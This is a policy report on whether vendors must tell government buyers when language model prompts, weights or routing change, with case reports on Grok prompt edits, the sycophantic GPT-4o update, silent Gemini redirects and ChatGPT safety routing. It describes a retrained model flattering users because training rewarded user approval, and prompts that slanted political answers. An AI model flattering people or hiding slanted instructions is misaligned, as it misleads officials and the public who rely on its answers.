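# Notice to Governments When Vendors Change the Values or Behaviour of Language Models

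## What governments buy, and what a vendor can change after the sale

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time, calculating each fragment from the text before it. Governments buy access to these models to draft letters, summarise files, write code and answer questions from the public. In most of these purchases, the model runs on a company's computers, and the agency sends text to it over a network without ever receiving a copy. The company can keep changing the model throughout the contract. An agency that tested a model in March may be using a different version in June, under the same name and at the same price.

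Purchasing officials and lawmakers now have to decide whether vendors must tell public buyers about changes to a model's values or behaviour, which changes to include, how early to give notice, and how to enforce the duty. Many people already use the models that governments buy. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

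In this report, the vendor is the company that holds the government contract, and the developer is the company that trained the model. They are often the same company. When they differ, the vendor is a reseller, which supplies the developer's model either directly or inside its own product.

### The layers of a deployed model

What appears on an official's screen depends on several layers, and different people control them.

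The bottom layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that the program combines with incoming text to compute a response. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or ratings, also changes the weights and can take as little as a few hours. Anyone who has the file can detect a change with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any number in it does. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to add knowledge to a model without changing the file it ships as, ran a check of this kind over about 24 billion weights. An agency that uses its model over a network can't run this check because it doesn't have the file.

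The system prompt, the layer above the weights, consists of standing instructions placed before the user's message, often hidden from the user. Several parties may each write part of it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes an order of precedence in which the developer's instructions come first, then those of the organisation that deploys the model, then the user's. Most of these parties see only their own text, and in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the whole prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) explains that deployers stay bound by the developer's basic rules, so an agency cannot count on cancelling a developer's instruction by writing a contrary one.

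A prompt is plain text, so an edit can take effect within minutes. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a service in which changes to prompts, document retrieval and workflows are all made through configuration, without redeploying the software. Such edits can also do harm that the vendor misses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that on 16 April 2026 it added an instruction to its coding assistant limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

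Most prompt text has little to do with values. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the words of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, and put roughly 58% under tools and protocols and 5% under safety policy. Their classifier was crude (it got 35 of 48 sample passages right), but the gap is wide. They also found that, on average, about 1,300 words were added or removed between consecutive dated releases of the prompts Anthropic publishes for its Sonnet models. A duty to report every edit would therefore produce many notices about tools and formatting, though a single changed sentence could still matter a good deal.

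Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that inspect the user's message or the draft answer and may block it. Systems tend to accumulate filters over time. *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that as more prompts, filters and rules are added, tightening one can change the system's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

Some services also choose between models for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Once a user reached a usage limit, "mini" versions took over. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models. Because such a router changes gradually, there may be no release date to put in a notice. Two officials who type the same question on the same afternoon can also get answers from different models.

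Many government systems also retrieve documents. Software searches a collection, such as a benefits rulebook, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. This layer is the easiest to inspect because, as *In-Cell Learning* points out, retrieved facts stay editable and traceable, while facts in the weights are diffuse and hard to revoke. The last layer is the serving software, which runs the weights and sets details such as numerical precision and how long the model may reason before it answers. Engineers adjust this software for speed and cost, and sometimes change the answers without meaning to.

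The usual position is roughly this, though contracts vary:

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it can change | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (new model) | Developer | Months to train, minutes to switch over | A new version name, if the developer issues one |
| Fine-tuning | Developer; sometimes vendor or agency | Hours to weeks | Often nothing, if the name stays the same |
| System prompt | Developer, vendor and agency, each for its own part | Minutes | Its own part |
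| Filters | Developer, cloud operator or vendor | Minutes to weeks | Blocked answers, seldom with a reason |
| Routing | Developer or vendor | Continuously | Sometimes a model name in the technical record |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever keeps the collection, often the agency | As soon as someone edits a document | Citations and an edit history, where the system keeps them |
| Serving software | Whoever runs the machines | Minutes to days | Differences in speed or quality, hard to trace to a cause |

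### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest way for a government to buy a language model is as a chat product. One company typically trains the model, writes the main prompt, sets the filters and runs the service. That company can know about every change, while the agency knows about the changes the company announces. The Pentagon's portal offers several such products. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August 2026, both cleared for sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns data security and does not check how the models answer contested questions.

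An agency can receive new weights through a product it already uses. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached government users through ChatGPT Enterprise. That product is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) described a move from a flat fee to payment by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. This pricing also does little to tie the buyer to a particular model, because a token count measures how much text is processed, whichever weights process it.

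With a programming interface, the agency or its contractor writes software that sends text to the model and receives text back. They also write much of the system prompt, and edits to the developer's chat products generally do not affect them. Anthropic's April edit affected users of its coding products but not customers on the programming interface. These customers can often choose a pinned version, a dated model that the developer promises not to alter before its retirement. The alternative is a moving alias, a name that the developer can point at a new version without the customer doing anything.

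A government cloud involves another firm, the operator, which runs the developer's model on machines cleared for official data, controls the serving software, and may add its own filters. The operator may hear about the developer's changes, and it also makes changes of its own.

An agency that buys through a reseller may not hear of a change to a model, because the reseller may not know of it either. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on or use models they do not own, and will frequently not know of a change unless the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition represents firms that would have to give notice, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. But its claim is consistent with how the trade works, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully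 calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the data-analysis company Palantir made much the same complaint about models it offers but does not control.

The chain between developer and agency can be longest when the model is a feature inside other software, such as a "summarise" button in a case-management system. The developer's customer is then the software company, which may sell through a reseller, and the agency may not know which model the button uses. A contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, covers such features when they are a material part of the product. The clause has applied since 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

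Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agency that runs such a model on its own machines, rather than the developer, decides when to replace it, and any notice of a change would have to come from the agency's own staff or the contractor who maintains the system.

### Kinds of change and kinds of right

Three kinds of change most directly affect a model's values and behaviour. A system prompt edit alters the model's standing instructions but not its weights. Opinion-directed fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to change what a model says on contested political, moral or social questions. A version change replaces the model behind a service with one that has different weights. Any of these is a silent change if it takes effect without notice to customers.

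Someone with access to the developer's logs could establish that a prompt edit or a version change happened. Whether fine-tuning was opinion-directed depends on its purpose, which the developer knows but outsiders have to guess. To outsiders, it looks like a version change, or like no change at all if the model keeps the same name. Changes can also happen at the same time. Anthropic introduced its word limit on the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7, so if a customer switched that day and got worse answers, either change could have been the cause.

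A vendor might notify a buyer before a change, which gives the agency time to prepare, or afterwards, which lets staff review answers that people have already relied on. A June 2026 draft of the GSA clause, which the Coalition quotes, required both. Contractors were to give thirty days' warning of a planned material change, meaning one large enough under the contract's own test to trigger the duty. They also had seven days to report a change once they identified it as materially increasing bias or degrading performance. Deadlines of that length suit version changes better than prompt edits. Anthropic's word limit lasted four days, so a report a week after the discovery would have come when the limit was already gone. A thirty-day wait for every edit would also have delayed the fix, because removing the line from the prompt was itself an edit.

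Notice alone does not give an agency the right to test a changed model or to refuse it. A right to test means access to the changed model before the old one is withdrawn. An earlier draft of the clause, from March 2026, required side-by-side access for 30 days with major versions and 15 days with minor ones, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A right to refuse lets the agency keep the old version, but somebody then has to keep running it, probably at extra cost and perhaps with flaws that the new version fixes.

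Publication makes the information available to everyone, including the citizens who receive the answers, but the official responsible for the contract may not notice it. The published information may also be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues matched five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up about a third of the published text and 9% of the leaked text. The researchers could not verify the leaks, and the comparison covers only one developer, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But if the leaks are roughly accurate, someone who followed only the published prompts would miss most of the edits to tool instructions.

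### An example: the benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot through a reseller to answer questions about housing support. The reseller adds a short prompt to the developer's chat service and lets it retrieve text from the agency's rulebook. Before launch, staff test the chatbot with 500 questions. It correctly answers 376 of the 400 about eligibility, or 94%. The other 100 touch on contested matters, such as whether a cap on benefits is fair. Staff judge 97 of those answers even-handed, and the agency approves the system.

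A month later the developer edits its system prompt to keep answers under 100 words, leaving the weights and the rulebook unchanged. The test results still show that the model can draw correct answers from the rulebook, but not that applicants receive those answers, because a rule with four exceptions may not fit into 100 words, and an applicant with an unusual case needs the exceptions. If the developer removes the instruction and nothing else has changed, the old results apply again.

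Suppose instead that the developer fine-tunes the model to be more critical of welfare spending and keeps its name. The 97 even-handed answers are no longer evidence of how the model handles those questions. The 94% is probably still worth something, because retrieval still supplies the right passages. But it is weaker evidence than before, because the training altered weights that the eligibility answers also depend on, and nobody at the agency has checked what else changed. Staff could rerun the 400 eligibility questions, get 94% again and wrongly conclude that the model was the same. Rerunning the 100 contested questions is more likely to reveal the change, provided they cover the subjects that the developer trained on.

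After a version change, earlier test results no longer describe the product in use. The questions, marking scheme and stored answers remain useful, because staff can put the same questions to the new version and compare its answers with the old ones. If the old version stays available for a while, staff can run both under the same prompt and rulebook to find out whether a difference comes from the new weights or from something else that changed around the same time.

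The reseller would probably learn of the version change from release notes and could pass the news on. The prompt edit might not appear in any notes. Perhaps only the developer's staff would know about the fine-tuning. In that case the reseller would have nothing to pass on, even if its contract required it to report everything it knew.

### Reasons given for and against a duty

Supporters of a notice duty argue that a later change to a system can invalidate the evidence an agency relied on to approve it, without anyone at the agency knowing. They also worry that whoever edits a prompt or fine-tunes a model on opinions may influence the officials who draft policy and the citizens who ask for help. Neumann and colleagues found that demographic details in a system prompt could bias a model's output, and they want auditors to examine prompts because the people affected cannot see them. Opponents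 point to cost and delay. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens (PSC, 2026). Too many notices could also make the important ones easy to miss, an objection the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised against a related duty to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours. Companies treat some details of their models as trade secrets, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June draft exempted these from its documentation duties. A detailed notice about a filter could also help people get round it, and a waiting period could delay an urgent security fix.

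## Case reports: edits to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through an app, a website or a programming interface, or by tagging the @grok account on X, the social network Musk also owns. Its replies on X are public, so people notice when they change and compare screenshots. This is probably the main reason the prompt edits that changed Grok's answers on contested subjects are so well documented. The clearest cases date from February, May and July 2025.

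### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

On the weekend of 22 and 23 February 2025, X users asked Grok 3, then xAI's newest model, who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. They had turned on a setting that displays the model's reasoning. According to TechCrunch (2025), that reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. A user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the system prompt, which VentureBeat reproduced. The prompt contained the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

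The Decoder (2025) explained that the line was part of Grok's search instructions. Grok could still search the web, but the prompt now excluded some of the pages it found. A buyer who tested only the search function would have seen nothing wrong.

TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once, and by Sunday morning Trump's name was back in the answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the edit and blamed an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that xAI reversed the edit once users pointed it out. He did not say in his posts when the edit took effect, so it is unclear how long the instruction was live.

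xAI also edited Grok 3's prompt after the model had named Musk or Trump when users asked whom it would execute. Few customers would object to that repair. But it is also an edit about how the model treats named politicians, and a notice rule written around subject matter would catch both.

### May 2025: the "white genocide" replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the @grok bot's prompt. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI later said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". That day the bot answered innocuous questions with text about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the targets of an organised extermination.

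The edit was easy to spot because it affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, they would have looked like ordinary answers with a slant, and people might have taken much longer to suspect the prompt.

The replies went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI explained them on the night of 15 May, roughly a day and a half after the edit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". xAI described the instruction without quoting it and, as Neowin noted, did not say who was responsible. It promised extra checks on employees' edits and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub,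 a site where programmers share files and their edit histories.

Grok then produced a reply casting doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. When users asked why, it generated replies attributing this to the edit of 14 May. Those replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit and the Holocaust reply were connected, so it remains uncertain whether one line about South Africa also changed answers on a second subject.

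### July 2025: five changes in ten days

In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in the US tended to be deadlier. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Several more changes followed, some deliberate and at least one apparently accidental. The dates below come from PolitiFact, Maginative, *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

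| Date in July 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|
| By 6 July | xAI added lines telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | An update to the software around the @grok bot brought back old instructions |
| Late on 8 July | xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line |
| 11 July | xAI added an instruction to "not blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
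| 15 July | xAI restored the permission to be "politically incorrect" |

On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted many of the posts, and by the evening the bot had stopped giving text replies. The next day, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. xAI gave a longer explanation late on Friday 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed "deprecated code" (old code that should have been out of use) for making Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The restored instructions encouraged the bot to match the tone of those posts and to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update was active for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific on 8 July. xAI said that the fault was independent of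 the underlying language model. If so, the weights never changed, and a duty to notify governments only of new models would not have covered the worst of the three incidents.

Some observers, including Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, blamed the "politically incorrect" line instead. Their suspicion was reasonable, since xAI deleted the line that night. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, because the line had been live for at least a day before the update, and no outburst on that scale followed when xAI restored it a week later. But xAI had released Grok 4 in between, so the two periods aren't directly comparable. The line and the old instructions were also active together for those 16 hours, and the combination may have contributed to the outburst.

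Musk doubted that editing the system prompt was the right fix. In a post quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours on the prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning from the model's original training.

### Running the old prompts again

The best evidence that xAI's wording changed Grok's political answers comes from a New York Times test, which The Decoder summarised. Through Grok's programming interface, the reporters asked it the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. This test isolates the effect of the prompts much better than collecting old posts does, because users' questions on X and the conversations around them varied.

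With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it named the left. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Telling an agency that worked on discrimination cases only that "the model is now more conservative" would have misled it. The text of the edit, with some answers from before and after it, would have been more useful.

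The test is limited because forty-one questions cover a small part of politics and reporters can recreate only the prompts they have. Still, WUSF (2025) says that the Times examined thousands of answers, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from a few odd replies. WUSF also reports that Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation and disinformation were the greatest threat to Western civilisation. He promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

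The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. A government agency whose contractor used that version with its own prompt might not have been affected by any of the July edits, while an official using Grok on X would have been exposed to all of them.

The Decoder reported that Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, though its official prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found in the published prompt files a line that xAI had added on 15 July, saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". This edit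 was meant to fix a behaviour that had arrived with a new version of the model and that nobody could have found by reading the earlier prompt.

### Later episodes without a known edit

In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, claiming, for example, that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions users had designed to provoke such answers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 users exploited a loophole involving their X profile biographies to make Grok post offensive messages.

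Neither report identifies an edit by xAI. Musk has an interest in blaming users, and the November explanation is hard for outsiders to check. But without a changed line or a date, neither episode can be counted with the 2025 prompt edits. If users alone were responsible, an agency would need security testing to deal with the August loophole, because notice of changes would not help.

### Who heard about the edits first

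None of these accounts mentions a message to business or government customers before an edit took effect. xAI may have sent private notices, but it could hardly have done so in February or May. xAI said that one employee made the February edit without asking anyone, and that somebody got around the review process in May. A vendor cannot give advance notice of an edit that its managers don't know about. The 7 July update raises a similar difficulty, since xAI presumably did not mean to restore old instructions.

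For those three changes, the useful duty would have been to report quickly afterwards, with start and end times. xAI chose the wording of the 6, 11 and 15 July edits, however, and could have sent it to customers a day or a month ahead.

Review by a second person would have been a better defence against the February edit than any notice clause, and xAI promised such checks after the May edit. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor for both review and notice.

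### xAI's published prompts

xAI began publishing prompts after the May incident. The first files included an instruction that Grok be "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which compares AI developers, recorded a promise of regular updates. The collection holds template files for the main chat assistant, for summaries of deep searches and for a feature called "Grok Explain", as SourcePulse describes it.

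The published prompt files gave outsiders some useful information in July 2025. Fortune described the "politically incorrect" wording on 8 July, the day of the antisemitic posts. A customer who checked the files could have known about the wording before most of those posts appeared, but could not have predicted from it that Grok would praise Hitler.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the published history of the prompt files for the sentence about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI itself had blamed, and did not find it. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it went live. That would help with ordinary edits, but it might not have caught the July text, which came back through surrounding code, unless the automatic system recorded the complete prompt that the model received.

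In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across Grok's products. Willison's finding is a reason to be cautious about the word "full", at least for July. Outsiders also cannot confirm from a file on GitHub which prompt is running on xAI's computers. Users can try to extract the live prompt, but this is unreliable. Willison first relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy was hiding its prompt, then added that a display bug might explain this, and then that the model might be finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

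The bigger gap for governments is that the public files may not include the prompts for the products they use. xAI describes the collection as prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot on X, and names no government product. A government edition may well have a different prompt. If so, an agency might see public edits that don't affect its system and never see edits to its own prompt.

### Federal sales and the objections to them

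xAI's federal business grew during and after these incidents. On 15 July 2025, the day xAI restored the "politically incorrect" permission, Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the Defense Department had chosen xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI for national security work. A separate contract, which would have given GSA's own employees access to Grok, fell through after the antisemitic posts. Even so, GSA reached a government-wide agreement with xAI that September, and it offers Grok to federal agencies for unclassified work until March 2027 at a nominal price.

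Objections also came from outside the agencies. In August 2025 a coalition led by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal use. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September to question the Pentagon award. Governments abroad acted as regulators rather than customers. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would ask the European Union to investigate.

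The Pentagon went ahead and signed an agreement on 22 December 2025 to put Grok on its GenAI.mil portal, according to *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, an announcement by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). In January 2026 Hegseth said in a speech reported by Air University that Grok would go live that month, but it did not go live until 31 August. The product, Starshield AI's Grok for Government, offers "auto", "fast" and "expert" reasoning modes and can help with work such as acquisition research (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). The Department of War promised "secure, consistent enterprise use" in its launch announcement, which does not mention system prompts or notice of changes.

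No public evidence shows that any of the 2025 edits affected a government deployment. GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 and did not include Grok until more than a year after the July incident. However, Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Musk then led, was using Grok heavily in its federal work. If its staff used the ordinary consumer product, they may have received answers under the edited prompts, but nobody has published logs that would show whether they did.

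Official testing reported in 2026 also leaves the question open. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring to see whether they would help plan a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four gave usable information after GAO got past their safeguards. But GAO ran one test per model and did not disclose which model gave which result, so the report provides little evidence about Grok in particular. GAO also did not examine political answers. By the time the findings appeared in November, all four companies said their products had improved, and an agency could not tell from the report how far the findings still applied to the version it was using.

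The 2025 cases show that a few lines of text can change a live product's political answers within hours, without a new model, but they don't show how often other vendors make such edits. xAI's owner complained publicly about Grok's answers, and anyone could read the bot's mistakes. Most of xAI's large competitors kept their prompts private, and their bots answered users in private conversations. If one of them made a similar edit, more carefully written than the one about South Africa, it could last for months before anyone outside the company found it.

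## Case reports: new versions, rerouted requests and serving faults

Outsiders could study the Grok edits because they had the text of several prompts. Retraining, rerouting and server faults leave no such text. Usually the first evidence came from people who found a model's answers worse, or just odd, and began comparing their experiences. Developers had planned some of these changes but did not expect others.

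### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. An official who asked it to check a weak policy draft might well have received praise.

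OpenAI trains these updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them.

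A small addition to the training signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if user approval counts for 30% of the total, it gets 0.68 and the flattering answer gets 0.69, so training now favours flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was broadly similar. The company believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

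OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The new version did well on standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison had much the same weakness as the training, since a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

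By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and, starting on Monday, spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It did not publish how many people had received the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollout was complete, so the number was probably very large.

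OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had explained too little in its release notes. Willison (2025) points out that ChatGPT used its own custom GPT-4o model. Software that called a dated GPT-4o version through the programming interface was therefore probably unaffected.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on. In its release note for GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, for example, it told users to expect answers "more measured and grounded in tone". The note covered both ChatGPT and the programming interface, but it appeared on the day of the update, so customers had no time to test the new tone beforehand.

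### Older models withdrawn when GPT-5 arrived

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from each consumer ChatGPT account when that account received GPT-5. Existing conversations with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5, and those with o3, a reasoning model, reopened in GPT-5-Thinking. Willison noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", meaning customers had no time when they could use both the old and new models.

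Users could see this change without running tests, because the old names disappeared from the menu. They complained at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paid users had it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model. The removal applied to consumer accounts, so it probably did not affect pinned versions on the programming interface.

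OpenAI kept that promise when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It announced the date beforehand and left the programming interface unchanged. But Vaughan (2026), in *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown*, writes that GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT's menu without warning on 12 June 2026, although OpenAI's official page listed a shutdown on 10 August. Vaughan adds that old conversations moved silently to GPT-5.5 equivalents. This account is weaker evidence than the events of 2025 because it comes from one programmer's blog and the August date may not have covered ChatGPT.

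### A dated Gemini model that became another model

Google's case is more worrying for a careful buyer because it affected customers who had chosen a model with a date in its name. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 05-06. Near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post mostly about better coding, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the previous version, 03-25, "now points to" the new one and that they did not need to do anything. Software that requested the March model now received the May model at the same price.

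A dated model name does not identify a pinned version unless the developer also promises not to change the model behind it. Google had called 03-25 a preview, and even an angry customer on its developer forum conceded that the preview policy technically allowed the switch. The customer was replying to *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a complaint from the makers of an app for people who had experienced sexual violence. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that the new model seemed to ignore developers' safety filter settings, which made some apps on such subjects unusable. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer who worked on the app, noticed the fault soon after the release. The forum reply blamed the redirection of the old name to the new model. Developers who chose to switch would have had the same trouble, but they could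 have tested the new model first.

Google published no figure for the share of customers affected. Users reported that the redirect covered the paid preview but not Vertex, Google's cloud service for businesses, or a free experimental version. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) reported the Vertex exception. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user of the free version checked the technical record returned with an answer and found the March model still named there.

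Google later emailed customers that it would discontinue 05-06 on 19 June. One recipient asked on the forum what would happen to 03-25, because "We're using it." Another user replied that 03-25 had already been gone for weeks. Unless the first customer was using Vertex, the notice in the blog post had not reached them, although their software depended on the model. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer who had noticed worse answers received confirmation that requests for 05-06 now went to the general release.

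### Requests that went to a different model

A router can change which model answers without changing any model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the user shows signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

On 27 September, users published technical data showing that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the router. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), which The Decoder noted was broader than the trigger in the original announcement. The router chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model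 only if the user asked.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, published under a pseudonym (Lex, 2025), examined 48 exchanges and argued that ordinary friendliness was enough to trigger the switch to a safety model. A plain request to shorten the last reply stayed with GPT-5. A similar request that began "That's amazing" and addressed the chatbot by a pet name went to the safety model. One pair of messages from a single user can't establish the rule, since the earlier conversation may also have mattered. The model names in the data are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's impression of tone. OpenAI did not say how many messages it rerouted.

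If a benefits agency used a service with such a router, an applicant who wrote in panic about an eviction could receive an answer from a model that staff had never tested, because the staff's test questions were calm and all went to the usual model.

A subscriber who used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, made a related complaint in 2026. OpenAI had warned in its launch post of 5 February, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), that it might send requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. A week later the subscriber found that the assistant had become slower and "got very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging, found GPT-5.2 named in the response, and posted the record in *Ask HN* (2026). The switch happened again after the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI, a step meant to restore full access.

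This customer could have learned from the launch post that rerouting was possible, but not that it was happening that afternoon. OpenAI was still planning notifications inside Codex, according to company text that a user quoted in a forum thread also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. For the programming interface, the company planned to return an error instead of substituting a model. An error interrupts the work but prevents an agency from relying on an answer from the wrong model.

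### Claude Fable 5 and its announced fallback

Anthropic handled most of its rerouting more openly when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Filters called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell the user each time. Buyers could therefore read the rule before signing a contract.

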